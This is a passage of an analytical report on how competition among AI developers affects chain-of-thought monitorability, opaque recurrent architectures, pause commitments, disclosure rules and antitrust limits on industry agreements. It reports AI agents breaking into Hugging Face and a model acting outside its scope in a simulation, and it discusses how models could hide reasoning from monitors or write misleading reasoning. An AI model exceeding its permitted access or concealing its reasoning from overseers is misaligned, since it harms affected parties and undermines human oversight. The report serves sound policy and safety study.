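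A better test would be whether a developer withholds a model for acting outside its scope when there has been no recent scandal and a rival is ahead. The GPT-6.1 Astra case meets only some of these conditions. It would also help to know how often GPT-6.2 Astra acts outside its scope in the UK institute's simulation. A rate well below 29.2% would suggest that OpenAI used the delay to fix the problem, while a similar rate would suggest that it waited for attention to fade.

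## What developers, researchers and buyers say about the trade-off

When a developer pauses work or withholds a model, more than one motive could usually explain the decision. Evidence about which motive mattered comes largely from developers' own statements, and all developers have something to gain from what they say. Their statements are most convincing when they go against the speaker's interests or were made before the speaker had a decision to defend.

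### Pachocki's fear of a race

On 1 September 2026, about four hours after The Information reported on Astra, Pachocki wrote on X that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". If rivals thought OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning, they might abandon it too.

Such a rumour would change nothing in the two-developer game, because a developer gains the same amount from an opaque design whatever its rival chooses. It matters only if developers are avoiding opaque designs on the condition that others do the same, as in the repeated version of the game. Pachocki apparently thinks developers are doing this. He also had a commercial reason to play down the report, since OpenAI launched Astra two days later.

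Some of this concern is older than Astra. Nine months earlier, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) had listed a shift to latent reasoning among four threats to monitoring. OpenAI had no publicly known recurrent model to defend at the time, so Korbak was probably sincere. After the report, he wrote that the day a leading developer trains a large recurrent model would be "one of the darkest in the current AI era", and that it had not come. He evidently doesn't count a small amount of recurrence, but he didn't say how much would count.

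In his essay *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki calls chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training works in new situations. He attributes its decline partly to the way models now work for customers, mixing their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes them harder to separate from the reasoning it tries to leave unsupervised. If he is right, competition to sell better agents could make models harder to monitor even if no developer changed its architecture.

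Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is defence against dangerous AI that others build. But he doubts that greatly accelerating research is right for the field as a whole, and he thinks no developer can responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. So a senior scientist at OpenAI is saying that the company's path may not be the best one for everyone, as the race models would predict. He proposes safety standards that would bind all developers. These would suit OpenAI, because a company near the front loses less from a common limit than one trying to catch up.

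### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Firstpost quotes a company statement about "heightened competition".

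The claim about competition needs evidence of developers giving up safeguards they wanted and saying that rivals are the reason. This case comes close, but competition was only one of the reasons. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also described two problems that a company without rivals would face: tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, that described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

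Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It had on its own put in place its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, at what it called reasonable cost. Anthropic therefore changed the policy because of a prediction about competition, before it had lost any ground by pausing. The policy also concerns safeguards in general and barely addresses whether models should reason in readable text.

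Anthropic replaced the promise with commitments that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until its lead is no longer significant |
| All competitors with such models can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
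| One competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The second row resembles the strategy that sustains cooperation in the repeated game, but it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single secretive company can keep it from applying. The table also omits the most likely situation, a close race in which nobody knows how careful the others are. This omission matters because Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon scored within five points of each other in November 2026.

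A company that wants to keep releasing models has a reason to blame competitors, but Anthropic also presents itself as a careful developer and could expect criticism for publicly withdrawing a safety promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter thezvi accused the company of basically giving up on hard commitments, but praised it for saying so before it broke one. Anthropic also gives an example of competition encouraging safety commitments, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one.

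### The staff letter

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

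A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 1,134 signatories on 28 July. Fortune (2026) reports that Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter and that both companies endorsed it within hours.

The signatories gave up little, because they asked for the ability to slow down later rather than for an immediate slowdown. Staff weren't acting alone, since Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI helped shape the wording. The companies also had money at stake. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes both as heading towards potentially record-breaking share offerings, although OpenAI said it would not go public that year. A common limit would spare them from explaining to investors why they had slowed down when a rival hadn't.

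The 267 people who signed anonymously are harder to dismiss because they could expect no public credit. The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies believe competition limits how careful any one company can be. It's weaker evidence that they are right, because most employees don't see how much a delay would hurt their company.

### Zuckerberg's case against a common slowdown

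Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks a developer can slow down alone. Mint's *Zuckerberg's 'Safety' Jibe at Rivals OpenAI & Anthropic* reports his view that a company with an unsafe model should delay it without waiting for competitors to agree. He says Meta postponed its Muse model by several months to work on safety and security. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he also argues that users will reject AI systems that don't act as they intend, and that companies face serious legal and financial consequences if their models cause harm. If he is right, developers that neglect alignment would fall behind.

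Meta has an interest in avoiding a common slowdown. Zuckerberg is campaigning for American open models, which he presents as an alternative to AI controlled by a handful of companies (Nolan, 2026), and a slowdown could make it harder for Meta to challenge those companies. Jensen Huang, who also expects market pressure to keep developers accountable, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that developers would need fewer of in a slowdown.

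Still, the Muse delay is a counterexample to the idea that competition prevents any company from waiting. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of the delay was for safety. Only Meta has described its reasons, and a company can easily blame a late product on safety concerns.

Zuckerberg's argument about users applies best to what Pachocki calls goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to do what someone asks. Pachocki worries more about value alignment, which includes whether the AI acts reasonably when instructions are unclear or when it believes nobody is supervising it. Users can judge goal alignment every day but seldom see a failure of value alignment. The argument also doesn't apply to readable reasoning, because a model could follow instructions well and sell well while writing down very little of its thinking.

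### Whether to defend readable reasoning

The report on Astra also started a dispute among researchers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He expected Astra itself to use only a limited amount of hidden reasoning, but feared that developers would keep adding more until models reasoned almost entirely in their activations. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, pointed out that OpenAI could increase the recurrence massively. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low, but said developers were already in something of a race to the bottom.

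These researchers fear that developers will move to neuralese in a series of small steps. In a looped model, depth is partly a setting that developers can raise without adding weights. Suppose each new model has 1.5 times the depth of the last and is slightly better or cheaper. No single step looks like a switch to neuralese, but after six steps the depth is more than 11 times the original. Going back could also become harder. The researcher Alex Mallen expects that agents might eventually communicate with each other in neuralese, and that developers would then lose a great deal by returning to natural language.

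Developers have always been able to increase depth by adding layers, but in open models they have done so only slowly. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because loops need less memory than extra layers. Delays and unstable training are practical obstacles to looped models, and developers have a commercial reason to overcome them.

Redwood had a professional interest in the matter because its investigation of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Greenblatt therefore knew firsthand what investigators would lose without it. Some critics softened their views when they learned more. Thomas Larsen, who works with Kokotajlo, first called the report very bad if true. After Pachocki's statement about depth, he said it was great news that the change was smaller than he had assumed.

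Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought it worthwhile to try to keep reasoning readable, but objected to making it a principle that a model's chain of thought (CoT) must stay legible. He called reading the CoT "so fragile as to be an unacceptable backstop for long-term AI safety", and said that strategies built on that principle were doomed. If CoT monitoring will fail as models improve, persuading every developer to protect it uses up goodwill that could go toward something more durable. Monitoring may also give false comfort. OpenAI supported its claim that Astra was well behaved with results from monitors that read the model's reasoning, though its own tests showed that this reasoning had become less informative.

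Achiam's position suited his employer, which critics were accusing of damaging CoT. But the evidence that CoT is fragile is good, and two of his opponents hardly dispute it. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early if it is still useful and has no replacement. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called CoT "our best current tool for safety & interpretability" and rejected the idea that interpretability research would make up for its loss. His view carries extra weight because he had a professional reason to say the opposite.

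Whether Achiam is right that developers shouldn't coordinate around CoT depends partly on how long doing so would delay a replacement. Suppose CoT monitoring works for two more years and then fails completely, and an equally good replacement arrives later. Keeping CoT would give overseers two extra years of protection, and would do more harm than good only if relying on it delayed the replacement by more than two years. Nobody in the dispute showed that it would, and developers can fund research on both CoT monitoring and its replacement. This calculation leaves out overconfidence, though. A company that trusts a weakening monitor might release a model it would otherwise have held back, making those two years less safe than they appeared.

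Shavit and Nanda have the better argument about whether to keep readable reasoning for now, and Achiam has a good argument against relying on it alone. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" suggested preserving the ability to monitor models by whatever method works. This would avoid tying developers to one technique, but it would also let a company drop readable text in favor of an unproven activation-monitoring tool, unless someone independent tested the tool first.

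### Forecasts of neuralese

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Larsen and others published in April 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses thousands of automated researchers to develop "neuralese recurrence and memory" in March 2027. In a note, the writers suggested that real companies had so far avoided the technique because it makes training harder to run in parallel. They expected better methods to make it worthwhile by April 2027.

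The report on Astra came six months before the fictional breakthrough, and Larsen at first took it as a sign that events were moving faster than the scenario. But in the scenario, OpenBrain's models pass rich internal states from one reasoning step to the next, much as Coconut does, whereas recurrent depth leaves the written reasoning in place. No leading developer was known to have built neuralese as the scenario describes it by late 2026, although a smaller step in that direction had apparently come early. That step also didn't need thousands of automated researchers, since people had published the basic method.

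In September 2026, Roon predicted that within a year monitors based on a model's internal workings would be at least as good as CoT monitors in every respect. Greenblatt doubted that strong tools of this kind would exist so soon, and noted that they could overtake CoT monitors simply because CoT had lost its value. Both kinds of forecast would be easier to judge if they included numbers, such as the date by which a leading model will reach ten times GPT-4's opaque serial depth, or the share of sabotage that an activation monitor will catch.

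### What buyers and the public say

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies in which 2,475 members of the public rated how much it mattered that people could understand an AI system's decisions in various uses. Participants valued interpretability whether the AI only made recommendations or decided by itself, and whether it was more or less accurate. They valued it most when the stakes were high and resources were scarce, as when a program allocates a limited supply of vaccine.

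Nussberger and colleagues then had participants weigh interpretability against accuracy. Most prioritized accuracy, and they did so most strongly in the same high-stakes, scarce-resource cases where they had cared most about interpretability. These preferences are compatible, since a patient may badly want an explanation and want the right treatment even more. The results suggest that public demand would protect interpretable designs least where an opaque one is clearly more accurate and a lot depends on the outcome.

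The participants had to assume that a trade-off existed, although researchers have found no strict trade-off for predictions from tabular data. A seller who tells buyers they must choose could therefore persuade them to give up interpretability without gaining anything. The studies also predate modern reasoning models and covered explanations for the people a decision affects. Someone who wants to know why an insurer rejected a claim may have no opinion on whether a developer's monitor can read a model's chain of thought.

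Companies show a similar gap between concern and action. In McKinsey's *Building AI trust* (2024), 40% of survey respondents named explainability as a key risk in adopting generative AI, but only 17% said they were working to reduce it. McKinsey sells advice on such risks, so it benefits when companies worry about them, but that doesn't explain why so few respondents were acting. They may have thought other risks were more urgent, or had no practical way to explain a purchased model's outputs.

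### What people say and what they choose

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which people show through choices that require them to give something up. AI developers have acted both less and more cautiously than their stated positions would suggest. OpenAI's leaders said that monitorability was critical but released a model that was less monitorable. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, then paused some of its training a few months later, after its security incidents. At least soon after those incidents, the company was more cautious than its policy required.

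A developer's choices can also give a misleading picture of its motives. A columnist in Mint concluded from Astra's release that Altman had decided the commercial advantage of less readable reasoning was worth pursuing. That may be true, but OpenAI could also have released Astra because it thought the loss of readability was negligible, or because it discovered the loss too late to change the design easily.

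Buyers have had even less chance to show what they want. The leading companies mostly sell summaries of their models' reasoning, and don't offer a more monitorable version of the same model at a higher price. If a developer sold one version for $10 and another with complete, independently tested reasoning for $11, the share of customers who paid the extra dollar would be better evidence of demand than any survey. It would still understate what readable reasoning is worth to everyone else, because customers have little reason to pay more to prevent harm to others. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, they harmed a company that had not chosen the model.

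## Rules and agreements that change which design wins

A law can make all developers bear the expense of a legible design at the same time, even if customers wouldn't pay extra for it. In the two-developer game with d = 0.05, a developer gains 3 by going opaque, so a fine of more than 3 would lead both to choose the legible design if it were certain to be imposed. US lenders have worked under a mild rule of this kind since the 1970s.

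### Credit scores and the duty to give reasons

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses an application must give its main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. It can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must be factors the lender used, and the official commentary suggests giving no more than four. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

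The traditional credit model is a scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up. One method the commentary accepts is to compare the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed. In an invented example, the pass mark is 150 and the applicant scores 115.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 40 | 55 | 15 |
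| Share of credit limit in use | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Income | 25 | 20 | None |

The lender would first name the share of the credit limit in use, then the payment record. Scorecards make the rule easy to follow, but they predate it. Fair, Isaac and Company, now called FICO, was selling them by the late 1950s, when lenders had little data and few computers. The law gave lenders another reason to keep using them.

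Lenders probably lost little accuracy by keeping readable models. In 2018, FICO ran a competition on home-equity credit lines that asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Cynthia Rudin's team at Duke University submitted a readable model instead, and reported that its accuracy was within one percentage point of the best opaque models. The difference is small, but a lender with $10 billion in loans would save up to $10 million by cutting defaults by a tenth of a percentage point.

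Other evidence suggests that lenders can gain from more complex models. The online lender Upstart reported to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2019 that its machine-learning model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. Upstart's model also used extra information, such as applicants' education and work history, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from complexity. Upstart achieved these results while still subject to the duty to give reasons.

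Lenders can use an opaque model and satisfy the rule with a separate program that works out the reasons afterwards. Many such programs use Shapley values, which give each factor a share of the result equal to what it adds, averaged over every possible order of adding the factors. Suppose a model refuses people only if they have both heavy debts and a short credit history. Whichever factor the program adds second causes the refusal, so the program attributes half of the refusal to each. A notice that lists both is accurate, but it doesn't tell the applicant that fixing either one would be enough.

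The CFPB warned in 2022 that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons for denying credit. Some firms meet this requirement by restricting the model itself. Equifax, for example, developed a neural network for credit scoring in which each factor can push the score in only one direction, which makes reasons easier to extract. Lenders seldom publish their models, so outsiders don't know how many restrict them this way and how many rely on explanations produced afterwards.

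The rule has therefore given applicants reasons without ensuring that the models are readable. A law that only required language models to show their reasoning might fail in the same way, because a developer could train a model to write a plausible account of an answer it reached by other means. Rules for frontier AI would have to require tests of whether the written reasoning helps an overseer catch misbehaviour, or limit how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down.

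### What rival developers have recommended

Researchers from competing companies agreed on the outline of such a policy in July 2025. Korbak and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon writing as individuals, asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability. Developers would publish the results in system cards and use the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. A developer that chose an architecture whose chain of thought (CoT) people couldn't monitor would explain the decision in the system card.

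They also allowed for exceptions. A developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if grading the reasoning made a model much better aligned. They worried that a firm promise to preserve chain of thought in its current form could rule out better safety methods.

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, went further on architecture. It recommended that developers prefer architectures that need a CoT for long chains of reasoning, until interpretability methods offer similar insight. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) qualifies this advice with "all else equal". All else is seldom equal, since developers are tempted by opaque designs only when those designs perform better or cost less. But the Forum also gives an example in which a developer accepts worse performance, turning down a slight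 gain in capability because it would make the CoT much harder to read.

The recommendation doesn't clearly forbid recurrent depth. A model that loops its layers twice still needs a chain of thought for a long task, so its developer could claim to follow the advice while doubling the reasoning the model can do between tokens. The Forum also says other considerations may override its recommendations, and warns that commercial pressure could eliminate this way of observing AI reasoning.

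OpenAI has promised to accept no loss of monitoring beyond a limit, but its November proposals still gave no figure for it. OpenAI could therefore release a less monitorable model without visibly breaking its promise.

### Reporting how much a model can hide

A measurable limit would need a common unit. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests using opaque serial depth, the number of computing steps a model can take in sequence between readable points. Companies would report the approximate depths of all their general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This would include internal prototypes, because a company can abandon an architecture more easily before it has built a product around it.

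A company could report its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated by the same method. Outsiders would learn how much hidden reasoning the architecture allows, but rivals would learn fairly little about how the developer built it. By Redwood's formula, for example, a depth of about 20,600 could belong to a 60-layer model looped four times or to an ordinary 240-layer model of the same width.

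Redwood argues that outside evaluators wouldn't need to see the architecture either. They could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false statements to them. This might work quite well, since many engineers have to know how a large model runs, and any one of them could expose a lie. It would work less well if a company let only a few people see the full design.

Measuring depth alone would miss some problems. For example, agents that share stored activations could communicate in ways people can't read while adding little depth. Redwood Research therefore also asks companies to test whether they can train models to misbehave without revealing it in their CoTs, and to let third parties check the results about every six months. Companies would also publish how they trade off performance and monitorability when they choose architectures.

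European rules already require some of this, though mostly in private. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a high-level description of a model's architecture and training, and of how these differ from those of the developer's other models. They also agree to report anything about the model that affects how well safeguards work, such as a less legible chain of thought.

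The Next Web reports that signatories must file this by the time a model reaches the market, with five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples would reveal little about hidden reasoning, but the AI Office would at least learn about a change such as recurrent depth. The code doesn't set a minimum for monitorability or a maximum for depth. The full reports aren't public, so they do little to assure one developer that another is holding back. OpenAI has signed the code, while Meta declined to in 2025.

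### A standards body and two proposals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have discussed creating a body that could write common rules. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed an organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. In mid-September the plan still lacked consensus, and at the end of November OpenAI was still asking for common standards. Tests before release could cover monitorability, but they wouldn't reveal a system's architecture unless developers also agreed to disclose it.

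The body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers. The law generally requires brokers that deal with the public to join the authority, and a government agency supervises it. An AI body with voluntary membership would lack both advantages, and a developer that disliked a rule on architecture could leave.

Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is "very real", but believes a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Researchers who care about readable reasoning could pressure developers this way, even if customers don't care about it. However, *On Dario’s Second Pacing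 the Frontier Essay*, published in the newsletter thezvi, suggests that some candidates name a practice mainly to show that they fit in at Anthropic.

Amodei doesn't leave the matter to recruitment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles he wants in law for developers at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess risks when they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
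- Government bodies or approved third parties would test and audit models, and authorities could block unacceptably risky ones.
- Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
- Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Authorities could stop the training or release of a model whose safeguards didn't match its capability.

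In this summary, none of the principles prescribes an architecture or requires readable reasoning. The last principle could still affect design if authorities counted monitorability as a safeguard, because a developer with an opaque model might then have to wait while a rival with a readable one went ahead.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, come closer to proposing such a rule. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability.

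This rule could reverse the commercial advantage of an opaque design if regulators enforced it. A technique that cut costs by 20% but kept a model below the threshold for six months would then be a poor choice. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. Developers also haven't agreed on the details. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the memo builds on a 22 November essay in which Pachocki asked developers to settle how much monitoring must improve before each threshold.

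The thresholds would be based largely on perplexity, for which lower is better. Perplexity equals e^(total loss / number of tokens), so it depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 400. If one divides the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their perplexities are about 7.4 and 5.0, and the second model looks more capable. Developers could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, but they would also have to agree on a text that none of their models had seen in training.

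Pachocki conceded, according to InfoCom, that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore use reinforcement learning to make a model much more capable without reaching the next threshold. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them.

OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. This matches the problem described in the race models. The account comes from a company that accepted some disadvantage by pausing, though it would also benefit from common standards.

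### Checking compliance without exposing secrets

A fine deters a developer only if someone is likely to discover the violation. In the two-developer game, a fine that is certain to be imposed has to exceed 3. If inspectors would discover an opaque design only one time in ten, the fine has to exceed 30.

Inspectors have had trouble getting access even to companies that invited them. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted considerable control over what outside evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. One proposal would have lab employees watch evaluators at work, and another would stop evaluators from working at two companies at once. Such rules would make it harder to compare rival developers' designs, and an agreement on architecture would require that comparison.

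The companies softened their position during the talks. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with could draw their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports. But architecture is confidential information, so OpenAI could still remove the architectural details an outside reader would need to judge the risk.

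The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that access for evaluators is valuable but hard to get. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They stood by their findings, but said fear of discouraging other companies from inviting evaluators had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

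Developers can also comply with a reporting law in form only. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI, alongside its own safety policy. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a critic's complaint that this framework has no binding provisions on internal use of models. A law on monitorability could likewise produce filings that differ from the policies a company's engineers follow.

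### Agreements between competitors

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would make buildings unsafe. In 1988 the Court upheld a verdict against a maker of steel electrical conduit. The company had helped pack a standards meeting with people who would vote to keep plastic conduit out of a model building code, and the steel industry had also cited safety.

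The second case is uncomfortably close to an AI standards body in which leading developers vote on which architectures are acceptable. An agreement to publish opaque serial depth would probably be easier to defend than a promise not to use a cheaper technique, because each company could still choose its own design. A law that set the limit would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves.

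Altman has played down the obstacle, saying in September that companies didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption, though they would need Washington's help with international coordination (ynet, 2026). He was more cautious in July, when, according to Inc. Russia, he said the main difficulty was finding a way to slow down that neither looked like collusion nor let the largest developers shut out competitors.

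David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, replied in September that companies wanting to slow down should do so without asking permission. He is right that antitrust law doesn't prevent a single company from keeping its models readable, but his advice doesn't stop a rival from gaining an advantage by making its models less readable.

### Developers who stay outside

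Not every developer would join. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff that some labs might not agree to pace their work. The Chinese state-linked newspaper *Global Times* dismissed Amodei's September plan as a Cold War tactic to hold back Chinese technology.

How much an outsider gains depends on the size of the performance penalty. In the experiments on small models, keeping reasoning in text required at most about 50% more training computation. If leading developers quadrupled their training computation every year, they would make up that difference in about three and a half months. Members of an agreement could keep readable designs and stay ahead if their lead was longer than that. They might be overtaken if their lead was shorter or the penalty was larger at frontier scale. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian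 states might build powerful AI first, but this argument is much weaker against a rule that delays members by a few months.

Architectures are easiest to check when developers publish their models' weights, since anyone can download a model and calculate its depth. But if a developer released a highly opaque model, no regulator could recall the copies, and other companies could build on them. A rule would have to apply before release to have much effect. Even then, a US law can't stop a foreign company from publishing a model at home.

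### Fixed costs and the politics of a law

Sacks mainly objects that Amodei's plan amounts to "regulatory capture". Axios quotes him arguing that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has similarly accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

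Fixed costs do take a larger share of a small company's revenue. An audit programme that costs $25 million a year would take 5% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.05% for one that earns $50 billion. But small developers may not have to pay. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the framework that Anthropic published in June, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Amodei's November principles likewise apply only at or near the frontier.

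With such thresholds, the burden would fall mainly on a challenger that has just grown large enough for the rules to apply. This would harm competition, but more narrowly than Sacks describes. Exempting small models also has a drawback. Safety advocates warn that people can download and customise them until few guardrails remain.

Calculating opaque serial depth should be cheap for a company that knows its own architecture, so this rule would favour large firms less than most rules do. Independent verification and repeated stress tests would cost more. A regulator could reduce large firms' advantage by funding both through a levy on revenue.

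Other critics think the proposals do too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would stop both readable and opaque systems above some level of capability, so it wouldn't favour either design below it.

The White House accord that leading developers signed in September endorses independent evaluation but doesn't specify how to do it. Axios observes that there were no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

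Democrats will still need Republican votes. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House of Representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Wiblin expects that a veto of a strong AI bill would be hard to override, but thinks narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting, might attract enough support from both parties. Whistleblower protection would also help evaluators check a developer's claims about its architecture without seeing the design.
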